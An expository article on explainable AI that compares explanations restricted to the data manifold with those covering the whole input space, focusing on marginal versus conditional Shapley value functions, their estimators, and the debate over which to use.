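# Explaining a model's behaviour on the relevant region of data instead of the whole input space

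## Why the choice of inputs changes the explanation

A machine-learning model is a function fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the entries on a loan application, and returns an output, such as a label or a probability of default. Large models have too many parts for a person to follow, so researchers in explainable AI have built methods that describe them in simpler terms. Such a description, called an explanation, might identify which features of the input raised the output or give a short formula that produces nearly the same results. The methods usually compare the model's output at one input with its output at others. The choice of those other inputs can change the explanation completely, even when the model and the prediction stay the same.

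### The input space and the data manifold

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that give each feature a share of a prediction, represents a model as a function f from an input space to the real numbers. The input space is the set of all inputs the model can accept, whether or not they make sense. A loan model with fields for age and years of employment will return a number for a nine-year-old who has held the same job for thirty years. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives retired children and people who finished high school before they were born as examples of inputs that common explanation methods can generate.

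Training constrains the model's function on only a small part of the input space. A training procedure adjusts the model's parameters until the average error on a sample of real cases is low, and developers then test the model on further cases from the same source. Neither step constrains the output for inputs unlike those cases. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) states formally that the training objective does not determine how well a model performs out-of-distribution, that is, on inputs from a different distribution than its training data.

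D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They studied image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. In each area, models that differed only in an arbitrary training choice, such as the random seed, performed similarly on held-out data but differently on stress tests, which are inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour.

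How a network behaves far from its training data depends on how it is built. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes two patterns. Regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation layers extend the last linear piece of their function outwards, so the output keeps growing. The outputs of many networks with high-dimensional inputs instead move towards a constant, close to the best single guess for the training data as a whole. Kang and colleagues observed this on eight datasets. The output in both patterns is not based on evidence about the inputs in question.

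Real inputs occupy so little of the space partly because features constrain each other. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank whose model uses both an applicant's income and the tax they paid. With a flat tax rate of 40 percent, tax is always 0.4 times income. The model accepts any pair of numbers, but every real applicant lies on one straight line in the plane of the two features. For example, an income of 50,000 paired with 45,000 in tax is off the line, because the tax on that income is 20,000.

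That line is a simple data manifold. A manifold may curve, but up close it looks like flat space of some fixed dimension. A manifold inside a larger one is called a submanifold. Anders and colleagues assume that real data lie on a submanifold with far fewer dimensions than the input space. This is plausible for photographs, since most arrangements of pixels look like static, though nobody can write down the constraints on photographs as one can for tax. Because of measurement error, real data tend to lie near the submanifold and seldom exactly on it. Inputs on or near the data manifold are called on-manifold, and all others are called off-manifold.

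### Two equal features and three models

Suppose two thermometers hang side by side and always show the same temperature. A model receives both readings, x1 and x2, so the data manifold is the diagonal x1 = x2. Here are three possible models and their outputs at four inputs. Only the first and last inputs can occur while both thermometers work.

| Model | (3, 3) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
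| A: x1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B: x2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| C: 2·x1 − x2 | 3 | 6 | −3 | 0 |

Models A, B and C give identical outputs at every input that occurs, so no collection of readings from working thermometers, however large, could tell them apart. The same is true of every model of the form a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2. An obvious way to test which feature matters for the output of 3 at (3, 3) is to set x2 to zero and look at the output again. Model A still returns 3, so x2 appears irrelevant. Model B drops to 0, so x2 appears to account for the whole output. Model C rises to 6, so x2 appears to have been lowering the output. Each result correctly describes its function, but the results differ only because the test uses (3, 0), an input that never occurs.

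The alternative is to stay on the diagonal, where the two readings can only move together. From (3, 3) to (0, 0), all three outputs fall by 3, and the same explanation, that the output equals the temperature, fits all three models. The models' behaviour on the data does not determine how to divide the 3 between x1 and x2, so the division has to come from a convention such as an equal split. An equal split gives x2 half the credit for the output of model A, whose formula does not contain x2. Some people find that absurd and others find it harmless, and much of the disagreement about restricting explanations is about this case.

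Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, proved a more general result for data on a diagonal. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on a random sample of data, for a user who already has the prediction. They studied SHAP, a widely used method that scores features by replacing them with values from other cases, on functions that are constant on each cell of a grid. The scores are informative when the data fill the whole square, but completely uninformative when the data lie on the diagonal and the functions average to zero there. In that case, one can change a function off the diagonal to produce any scores that a function of this kind could have, without changing any of its predictions on the data.

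### Two restrictions with similar names

Researchers have proposed two ways to narrow the inputs behind an explanation, and the word "sub-manifold" appears in both. One is to keep only realistic inputs, which excludes (3, 0) because no such reading exists. The other is to keep only the part of the data that a question concerns. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024) work on regression models, which predict a quantity, and point out that "why is the output above 0?" and "why is the output above 50?" need different answers. Cases with outputs near 10 are realistic but of little use for explaining why an output is above 50. They use "sub-manifold" to mean the cases whose outputs fall in a given range, which is looser than the geometrical meaning.

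An input can satisfy one restriction without satisfying the other. Suppose a question about the thermometers concerns only outputs between 2 and 4. The input (3, 2.9) gives an output in that range under all three models and lies very close to a real case, but it is off-manifold. The input (100, 100) is on-manifold but irrelevant to the question. "Region of interest" means the inputs that an explanation has to cover, whether one restriction or both determine them.

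### Where the families of explanation get their inputs

One large family of methods removes features to produce feature attributions, which are numbers for each feature's contribution to the output. Few models can run with a feature missing, so these methods need a rule, called the value function, for the output when only some features are known. Sarpong and Commey compare several. The marginal rule fills in the missing features with values from a reference set, regardless of the known features, while the conditional rule uses only values that occur together with the known ones. If model B has x1 = 3 and x2 is missing, the marginal rule combines x1 = 3 with every temperature in the record and returns the average temperature. The conditional rule allows only x2 = 3 and returns 3. A simpler, related method shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much the model's error grows. Hooker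 and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, observe that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

Gradient methods use slopes. The gradient of a model at an input lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes by a tiny amount. It depends only on a very small neighbourhood, but that neighbourhood extends in every direction, including directions that leave the data manifold. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes over a longer distance. It starts from a baseline x′, a reference input such as an all-black image, and follows a straight path to the input x. The attribution of feature i is

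$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha,$$

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The attributions sum to the difference between the outputs at the two ends. Sarpong and Commey show how much the baseline matters with the model x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives one half. From (1, 0), the first feature receives nothing and the second receives 1, since only the second changes along the path. The path can also cross strange territory: halfway between two photographs lies a double exposure.

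A local surrogate is a simpler model, often a straight-line formula, fitted to approximate the original model around one input. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, generates altered copies of the input, records the original model's output for each, and fits the simpler model to the results. How LIME alters the copies therefore determines which behaviour the surrogate approximates.

The last family of methods examines the inside of neural networks. A network computes its output in layers, and the vector of numbers that a layer produces for an input is that layer's activation. To find out what a layer contributes, researchers overwrite part of its activation, often with numbers recorded from a different input, and see what happens to the output. The layer may never produce the resulting vector for any real input, which is the same difficulty as with (3, 0). *Causal Abstraction* (2023),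 a theoretical framework for this kind of work, lets the investigator choose the probability distribution over interventions to suit the use.

### Faithfulness depends on a set of inputs

A convincing explanation can be wrong, so Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility (how convincing people find an explanation) from faithfulness (how accurately it represents the reasoning behind the model's prediction). They found that many tests of faithfulness rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same predictions.

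In the thermometer example, models A and B make the same predictions on the diagonal, so under the assumption a method that credits x1 in one and x2 in the other is unfaithful. Their predictions differ over the whole input space, where a method that gives both the same explanation has missed a real difference. Whether the assumption requires the two explanations to match therefore depends on which inputs count. Jacovi and Goldberg thought that perfect faithfulness would probably never be found, and one of their suggestions was to grade it separately for different regions of the input space.

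For surrogates the dependence on inputs is explicit in the mathematics. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement between a surrogate g and a model f as

$$D_\mu(g,f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big],$$

the average squared difference over inputs drawn from a distribution μ. The formula has no value until someone supplies μ. In one experiment Burger trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points, picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided, and fitted a surrogate around each from 3,000 random perturbations. On fresh perturbations the average disagreement was 0.0536. Within 0.3 units of the location, the very place that the surrogate was supposed to explain, it was 0.1094, about twice as high. The overall average conceals this because, with Burger's sampling, only about 4 percent of the perturbations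 land that close.

Measures for other kinds of explanation have the same gap. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sensibly proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, but it doesn't specify what counts as "related". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, rewrote eight existing criteria in a common form and found that each has to specify a set of comparison inputs, a standard for judging the model's response to them, and a way of combining the judgements. Criteria that specify these differently can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring faithfulness alone leaves these choices open, and that the purpose of the explanation has to settle them.

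### Should an explanation stay near the data?

The main argument for restricting an explanation to the relevant region is that the model has learned nothing about inputs unlike its data, and nobody uses it on them. To demonstrate the problem, Hooker and Mentch generated 200 points with two strongly correlated features, x1 and x2, made the response equal to x1 plus a little noise, and trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Among the data points, the forest came close to the true pattern, in which only x1 matters. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, its output also varied with x2 because of how trees extrapolate. A method that samples the corners will report this variation as the importance of x2. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) makes the strong claim that outputs at inputs absent from naturally observed data cannot count as indicative of the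 model's behaviour. It also notes that the usual remedies need either an estimate of the data's density or a causal model, and both can be harder to obtain than the classifier under study.

One argument against restricting the explanation to the data is that the forest's output in the corners does depend on x2. This dependence is part of the model, whatever its cause, and an explanation restricted to the data omits it. The omission matters because inputs change. If the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 on a day when the first reads 3, the input is (3, 0), and the three models return 3, 0 and 6. Someone told only that "the output equals the temperature" would have had no warning that the models could disagree.

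*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) contains a theorem to the same effect. For any single explanation model that simplifies the original, there is a distribution on which the original still does well and the explanation does badly. Shifting weight towards rare inputs where the explanation was already wrong produces such a distribution. For example, "the output is x2" has zero error as an explanation of model A on the diagonal. If a share λ of the inputs becomes (3, 0), the explanation's mean squared error rises to 9λ, while model A still outputs the right temperature.

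The findings of D'Amour and colleagues can be used to argue both for limiting an explanation to the relevant region of data and for covering the whole input space. If a random seed determines how a model behaves away from its data, a detailed explanation of that behaviour describes an accident of training that might change if the model were retrained. But a deployed model includes the accidents of its own training, and the stress tests showed that such differences can affect its outputs in practice. Burger allows for more than one choice of inputs, since explaining plausible cases and explaining hypothetical changes to a case may require different sets.

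## Shapley values for an outlier detector and for abalone

Shapley values are a good test of the argument for staying near the data, because one part of the method, the value function, determines which inputs the model receives. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) replaced only the value function. They compared the resulting explanations on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer, and then on real data on abalone, drug use, incomes and handwritten digits.

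### The formula and its two value functions

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the features take the place of the team members and the model's output takes the place of the earnings. The Shapley value of feature i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

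where N is the set of all n features, S is a set of features that are already known (a coalition), and v(S) is the output that the value function assigns to that coalition. The bracket is the change in output when feature i becomes known too. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the sum is the average change over every order in which the features could become known. The Shapley values of all the features add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gap between the output for this input and the model's average output.

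The formula leaves the choice of value function open. With x_S for the known features and x′ for a record drawn from the data, the marginal rule is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x')}\big[f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\big].$$

Under the conditional rule, x′ has to match the known features:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x_S)}\big[f(x')\big].$$

As Sarpong and Commey note, the marginal and conditional rules agree only when the features are independent of each other. In the thermometer example, suppose that model C, 2·x1 − x2, is given the reading (3, 3) and that the temperatures on record average 0. Under the marginal rule, the value is 0 with nothing known, 6 with only x1 known, −3 with only x2 known and 3 with both known. x1 adds 6 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is 6 and that of x2 is −3. Under the conditional rule, either reading fixes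 the other, so the value reaches 3 as soon as one of them is known, and each feature gets 1.5, for the same total of 3 as under the marginal rule.

Frye and colleagues call the marginal rule's composite inputs splices, because each joins part of one record to part of another. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) gives an example from a loan dataset that lists both age and life stage. A rejected applicant is 35 and in the "middle" life stage. If the method keeps the age and copies the rest from a 63-year-old, it creates a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". No such row can exist, because age determines life stage. The marginal explanation ranked life stage as the main driver of the prediction, with a score of 0.23. When Lee and colleagues allowed only combinations in which life stage matches age, the score for life stage dropped to exactly zero and age ranked first.

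### An outlier with a known explanation

That example shows that splicing changes explanations, but not which explanation is right. To test that, Frye and colleagues generated 10,000 points with 20 numerical features each. Each point has a hidden value, 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 99 percent of the points, the inliers, every feature is a noisy reading of the hidden value, so all 20 numbers lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In the other 1 percent, the outliers, the first five features are readings of the opposite value. An outlier might have its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0, which is an unusual combination even though each number is ordinary on its own.

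They made eight datasets of this kind, with a noise level (the standard deviation of the readings) between 0.01 and 0.15, and trained an isolation forest on each. An isolation forest flags points that a few random cuts can separate from the rest of the data. Every forest reached 100 percent accuracy.

In an outlier, the first five features break a correlation that holds in 99 percent of the data, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those features had the five largest Shapley values. A quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise, and two-thirds at a noise level of 0.15. The conditional explanations had a "dramatically lower" error rate across this range, which the paper plots but does not state as a number. For one outlier, at a noise level of 0.05, the marginal explanation gave x7, an ordinary feature, more credit than x2, x4 or x5.

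To see how the credit is divided, suppose a simplified detector returns 1 if any features disagree and 0 if all agree, and ignore the noise and the rare outliers in the data. The point to explain has five 1s and fifteen 0s. Under the conditional rule, a coalition that contains only 1s or only 0s is consistent with an inlier, so its value is 0. The value jumps to 1 when the coalition first contains both. In three-quarters of the orderings, one of the fifteen comes first, and the credit then goes to whichever of the five appears earliest. Each of the five therefore gets 0.75/5 = 0.15, which is nine times the 0.25/15, or about 0.017, that each of the fifteen gets.

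The marginal rule inserts the known features' values into a randomly chosen record. Suppose only x7 is known and equals 0. Half the time that record is all 1s, so inserting x7 creates an outlier with nineteen 1s and one 0, which the detector flags. The feature x7 then gets credit for breaking a correlation that it did not break in the original point. Averaged over all orderings, each of the five features gets 0.10 and each of the fifteen gets 0.033, so the ratio shrinks to three to one.

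The order is still right in this idealised case, but a real isolation forest returns a graded score, and its training data contained nothing like nineteen 1s and a 0. Because the five features have a smaller lead, irregularities in those scores can rank an ordinary feature above one of them. Frye and colleagues found the cause in the forest's outputs for coalitions without any of the first five features. The conditional rule produced scores like those of real inliers, while the marginal rule produced a very different distribution, including scores that indicate outliers.

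The test sampled both value functions directly from the distributions that generated the data, so it doesn't show how well the conditional rule works when someone has to estimate it. It also assumes that the forest flags a point for the same reason that the point is unusual in the data. The marginal rule gives x7 credit because x7 does raise the forest's score in some spliced records, but this is of little help to someone who wants to know why this particular point stands out.

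### Abalone, drug use and shares of accuracy

Shapley values can also describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Frye and colleagues define a feature's global value as its average Shapley value for the probability the model gives the correct class. The global values add up to the model's accuracy minus an offset related to class balance, where accuracy is measured by drawing labels at random from the model's predicted probabilities. Each global value should therefore be the share of accuracy that the feature contributes, and a negative value should mean that the feature makes the model worse.

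A public dataset records the physical measurements and ages of abalone, a type of sea snail. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to classify each snail as younger or older than the median, with 78 percent accuracy on test data. Four of the features are weights and three are lengths, and they correlate tightly because larger snails are both longer and heavier. A splice can easily combine the length of a large snail with the weight of a small one. The marginal rule gave one feature a large negative global value, while the global values stayed positive under the conditional rule.

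A smaller synthetic example shows how a useful feature can get a negative value. One feature can be read as the severity of a disease, the other as the intensity of treatment, and the label as death. Sicker patients get more treatment, so treatment is associated with death, even though it slightly lowers the risk at any fixed severity. The marginal rule puts too much weight on combinations that are rare in the data, such as a mild case with intensive treatment that ends in death, and so gives treatment a negative value. This value is the correct average over the spliced inputs, but it cannot be a share of the model's accuracy, because accuracy is measured on real inputs.

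The conditional rule is more closely connected to prediction. If a model outputs the true probability p(y | x) of each label, then averaging its output over the missing features, given the known ones, produces p(y | x_S), the best possible prediction from the known features alone. The conditional Shapley values of a very good model therefore measure how much each feature helps to predict the label.

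Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use. A random forest used ten yes-or-no features about other drugs to predict whether people had ever taken LSD, with 82.2 percent accuracy. With only ten binary features, they could find records that matched the known features exactly, so the conditional rule needed no further model. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features and used its accuracy as v(S) in a new Shapley calculation. The results agreed with the conditional values of the original forest. Tree SHAP, a fast version of the method for tree-based models, roughly matched the marginal values instead.

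This is good evidence that conditional values reflect the information in the features. It is weaker evidence about the original forest, since 1,023 of the forests compared had fewer inputs. Critics also object that the conditional rule can credit a feature the model never uses. Marginal values, however, depend on outputs that no real record produces, so off-manifold explanations can be manipulated to misrepresent how much a model relies on a sensitive feature such as gender.

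### Two ways to estimate the conditional rule

The method needs a conditional distribution for every coalition, but matching records exactly is rarely possible. When measurements are continuous, hardly any two records share even one value. Frye and colleagues proposed two alternatives to exact matching.

Their unsupervised method learns to fill in missing features. It starts from a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder turns a record into a distribution over short codes z and a decoder turns a code back into a distribution over records. They added a masked encoder, which receives only the known features, with −1 in place of each missing one. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the difference between the masked encoder's distribution over codes and the one that the ordinary encoder produces from the full record. A further penalty keeps the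 codes close to a smooth standard distribution. To fill in a coalition, one draws a code from the masked encoder r and decodes it with p:

$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p_\theta(x' \mid z)\, r_\psi(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

The model's average output over many such completed records estimates v(S). The autoencoder depends only on the data, so it can be reused for any number of models.

The supervised method trains a surrogate g to predict the original model's output for a complete record from the known features alone, without filling in the missing ones. Training minimises the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's output. Many records with different outputs can share the same known features, and the prediction with the lowest average squared error is the mean of those outputs, which is the conditional value. The surrogate needs retraining for each new model, but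 in these experiments it needed roughly a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision.

The squared difference also serves as a test of any estimate of v(S). These are the errors on held-out data:

| Dataset | Marginal splicing | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
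| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

An error of zero is impossible because the known features don't fully determine the output. For drug use, exact matching gives the lowest achievable error, 0.0436, and any excess above it is the average squared distance from the true conditional value. The square root of this excess gives a typical distance of about 0.02 for the surrogate, 0.10 for the autoencoder and 0.14 for splicing, on outputs that are probabilities. So even with ten binary features, the autoencoder removed only about half of the squared error that splicing adds. The minimum is unknown for the other datasets, so the table doesn't show how close those estimates came. Two of the table's comparisons are also less fair than they look, because the surrogate trains on the quantity the table reports and marginal splicing isn't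 designed to estimate the conditional value.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) identified a specific fault in each estimator. The autoencoder generates a whole new record without holding the known features at their known values. If a coalition includes a shell length of 0.5, the generated record may have a slightly different length, so the average is over the wrong set of abalone.

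Yeh and colleagues also object to the surrogate because, on a finite dataset, the surrogate with the lowest possible training error returns the average output over the training records that match the known features exactly. If every value in the data is unique, one feature is enough to identify the record, and v(S) equals the full output for every coalition except the empty one. All features then get the same Shapley value, whatever the model does. In practice, people prevent this by stopping training early or limiting the network's flexibility, but the explanation then depends on how the surrogate smooths between records. Yeh and colleagues add that the surrogate never uses the original model's outputs away from the data points, although a true conditional average would include plausible inputs missing from the dataset.

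### Better estimates, and how far to trust them

Later researchers have mostly accepted Frye and colleagues' definition of the conditional value function and tried to estimate it better. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods into six classes. Four fill in the missing features by sampling them independently, sampling from similar records, assuming a known type of distribution such as the Gaussian, or training a generative model. The other two predict the output directly, using a separate regression for each coalition or one surrogate for all coalitions. One of the generative models, VAEAC, extends Frye and colleagues' autoencoder.

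In their simulations, the values were most accurate when the assumed type of distribution was correct, but the type is seldom known for real data. When it is unknown, they recommend a generative model, or a regression of the same form as the model under study. A surrogate's training set also grows quickly with the number of features. Training on every coalition of 1,000 records takes 254,000 rows for 8 features and more than 65 million for 16. The *shapr* package (2025) offers both the filling-in and the regression approaches in R and Python.

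*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) replaced the separate regressions with TabPFN, a network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and predicts without further training. Olsen and Christensen again used the abalone data, but with a model that predicts a quantity, so the errors are on a different scale from those in the table above. With the seven continuous features, the error was 8.679 for independent drawing, 1.182 for VAEAC and about 1.14 for TabPFN. With all eight features, TabPFN took 4 minutes and VAEAC about 12 hours, though on different hardware.

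The choice of estimator matters less here than whether to condition at all, but that isn't true for every dataset. On a wine dataset, where the model being explained was a random forest, TabPFN's errors ranged from 0.129 to 0.145. Independent sampling also had an error of 0.145, while separate random-forest regressions had an error of 0.071. TabPFN does best when the model's output varies smoothly, and a random forest's output changes in steps.

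None of these errors measures how uncertain a particular Shapley value is. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) derived confidence intervals for a global version of the conditional values. The method describes the dependence between features with a copula, a function that joins their separate distributions into a joint one. In simulations with 500 records and independent features, the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 percent of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, this rate fell to 73 percent for one and 68 percent for the other, and more data did not raise it. The rate also fell, to 80 and 88 percent, when the copula was of the wrong type.

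The failure occurs when features are strongly correlated, which is also when the conditional rule is most needed, because strong correlation makes splices unrealistic. The continuous abalone features have an average correlation of 0.89. For correlations of about 0.9 and above, Gnasso recommends either giving one score to the whole group of correlated features or estimating the uncertainty by resampling the data.

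People who know the constraints on the data can avoid some of the estimation. Lee and colleagues read rules such as "age determines life stage" from the structure of a database, or detect them in the table, and exclude any splice that breaks them. They do this because errors in an estimated conditional distribution pass directly into the Shapley values. Their approach works well for exact rules but is less useful for abalone, whose weights and lengths are related only statistically. *GRAIL* (2026) fills in missing stretches of time series such as heartbeats. It uses a Gaussian process, a distribution over curves that takes account of the retained features and the values at the edges of the gap. How realistic the curves are depends on how well the Gaussian process describes the signal.

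Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026), in *MotionBench-XAI*, tested how much the method of filling in unknown features matters, using five synthetic datasets of movement-like sequences for which they could compute exact Shapley values. Generative models improved the explanations only when their conditional distributions were accurate. The choice of whether to group inputs by body joint, by time window or by both mattered more than the choice of filling method. Unlike Frye and colleagues, they average the filled-in values first and run the model once on the average. With the outlier data and no features known, that average would be a record of twenty values near 0.5, which is itself off the manifold.

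The marginal rule remains the usual choice. Gnasso notes that recent releases of Tree SHAP use it by default. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the Shapley values of neural networks, calls it the "standard" value function. These bounds remove the error from sampling coalitions, but the definition still uses spliced inputs. The marginal rule is common partly because splicing needs no extra model. There is also an argument of principle, which Gnasso accepts, that the marginal rule measures what happens to the output when someone intervenes on a feature, while the conditional rule measures what the feature reveals about the output in the data.

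## Two correlated features, only one of them used

The strongest argument against conditioning on the data starts from the claim that only the marginal rule measures an intervention. To illustrate the argument, take the model f(x1, x2) = x1, which receives two features but uses only the first. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.85, and the input to explain is x1 = x2 = 1. The output there is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two Shapley values must sum to 1.

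### The calculation

With two features there are four coalitions, and these are their values under each rule:

| Known features | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.85 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give different values only when x2 alone is known. The conditional rule then averages x1 over cases in which x2 = 1. For standard normal features, that average is the correlation times x2, or 0.85. The marginal rule averages x1 over all cases and gets 0.

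Averaging over the two orderings gives, under the conditional rule,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.85)=0.575, \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.85-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.425.$$

Under the marginal rule,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=1, \qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.$$

So conditioning gives 42.5 percent of the credit to a feature that cannot change the output. In general, the same steps give φ2 = 0.425·x2 and φ1 = x1 − 0.425·x2. At x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 1, x2 gets 0.425 and x1 gets −0.125, even though x1 alone determines the output. At this correlation, x2 gets the larger absolute attribution for about 32 percent of inputs.

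### Observing a feature and setting it

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the problem to a confusion between observing a value and setting it. They distinguish the real properties of an object from the numbers entered into the model. Observing that x2 is 1 is a good reason to expect a high x1, but entering 1 for x2 in the model doesn't change the number entered for x1. In causal notation, E[f | x2 = 1] is 0.85, but E[f | do(x2 = 1)] is 0, where "do" means that someone sets the value from outside.

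On this view, an explanation of a model describes how its inputs affect its output. The inputs cause the output by construction, so the explanation doesn't require knowing how the real-world properties influence each other, and the average under an intervention equals the marginal average. The original SHAP paper defined its values with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages were the right quantity, and that it is a mistake to try to "improve" SHAP with better conditional estimates.

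Their experiments add little to this argument because they assume the definition in dispute. They used linear models and took a feature's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Marginal values came closer to this product than conditional ones did, but the product is itself the feature's marginal Shapley value in a linear model.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, make a similar complaint in terms of axioms. People often justify Shapley values by the formula's guarantees, one of which is that a player who never adds anything gets nothing. This guarantee applies to the value function v, which under the conditional rule depends on the data as well as the model, so a feature can affect v even when f ignores it. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used three of the ten features,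 but conditional values gave credit to the other seven too. They worry that in a fairness review, a company that had removed a sensitive feature from its model could appear to be using it. Their alternative, Baseline Shapley, fills in missing features from one fixed reference input. In the example, it gives 1 and 0 with a baseline of (0, 0).

"Interventional" can also refer to interventions on the real features, which may affect each other. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves "causal" for values that also count these effects. Such values depend on why the features are correlated, which the example does not specify. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 does not change x1, and the values are 1 and 0. If x2 causes x1, raising x2 to 1 raises x1 to 0.85 on average, and the values are 0.575 and 0.425 again. Interventional values can therefore also give x2 credit, if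 the question is about the world and the model together.

### Applicants, auditors and biologists

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) argues that neither rule is right in general. Marginal values are true to the model, so they suit a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. A cancer biologist who wants to know which genes matter, and cares little about any particular regression, is better served by conditional values, which are true to the data.

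For the applicant's case, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on loan records from LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the top ten to their means one at a time, and recorded the predicted log odds of default after each step. Rankings from marginal values lowered the predicted risk much faster. They point out that this is expected from the algebra, since a feature's marginal value in a linear model is the change from setting that feature to its mean. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature and leave the rest as they are.

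The biologist's case used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a drug response simulated from 40 of those genes, plus noise. The model was a Lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only some genes from a correlated group. If the Lasso drops a gene that affects the response and keeps a correlated one, the marginal rule gives the dropped gene no credit. Conditional values share credit among correlated genes, and they recovered more of the 40.

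However, a different model, an Elastic Net, which shares its weights among correlated features, achieved similar results with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. Someone who wants to learn about the data may do better to choose a suitable model than to use an explanation method to make up for an unsuitable one.

An auditor may or may not want an explanation to credit a feature the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model did not receive body mass index, but conditional Shapley values still gave it credit because it correlates with waist size and other inputs. This is a false alarm for an auditor checking whether a company deleted a forbidden feature, but useful evidence for one who suspects that permitted features are standing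 in for it. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) likewise argues that the choice of distribution depends on the purpose of the explanation and that no distribution is correct in itself.

### A catch-22

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, are less accommodating. They call the choice a catch-22. One of their objections to conditioning is that the answer depends on which features someone decides to list. Suppose the dataset in the example also contains x3, an exact copy of x2. The model is still f = x1. Any coalition with x2, x3 or both, but without x1, now has the value 0.85, and the conditional values become

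$$\phi_1=\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac23(0.15)\approx0.433, \qquad \phi_2=\phi_3=\tfrac13(0.85)\approx0.283.$$

The only feature in the formula now gets less than half of the credit because the data contains an irrelevant column twice. Under the marginal rule, the values are 1, 0 and 0.

Their objection to the marginal rule is the familiar one that it creates impossible inputs. For example, if a third feature is always the product of x1 and x2, the rule will combine x1 and x2 from one case with the product from another. Simple linear examples hide this problem because the formula x1 gives sensible outputs everywhere. The case for the marginal rule therefore looks better in the example than it would for a random forest or a neural network.

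No default has emerged since. Olsen and Christensen wrote in 2026 that the conditional version "has become standard", but Verified SHAP calls the marginal version "standard".

### ManifoldShap

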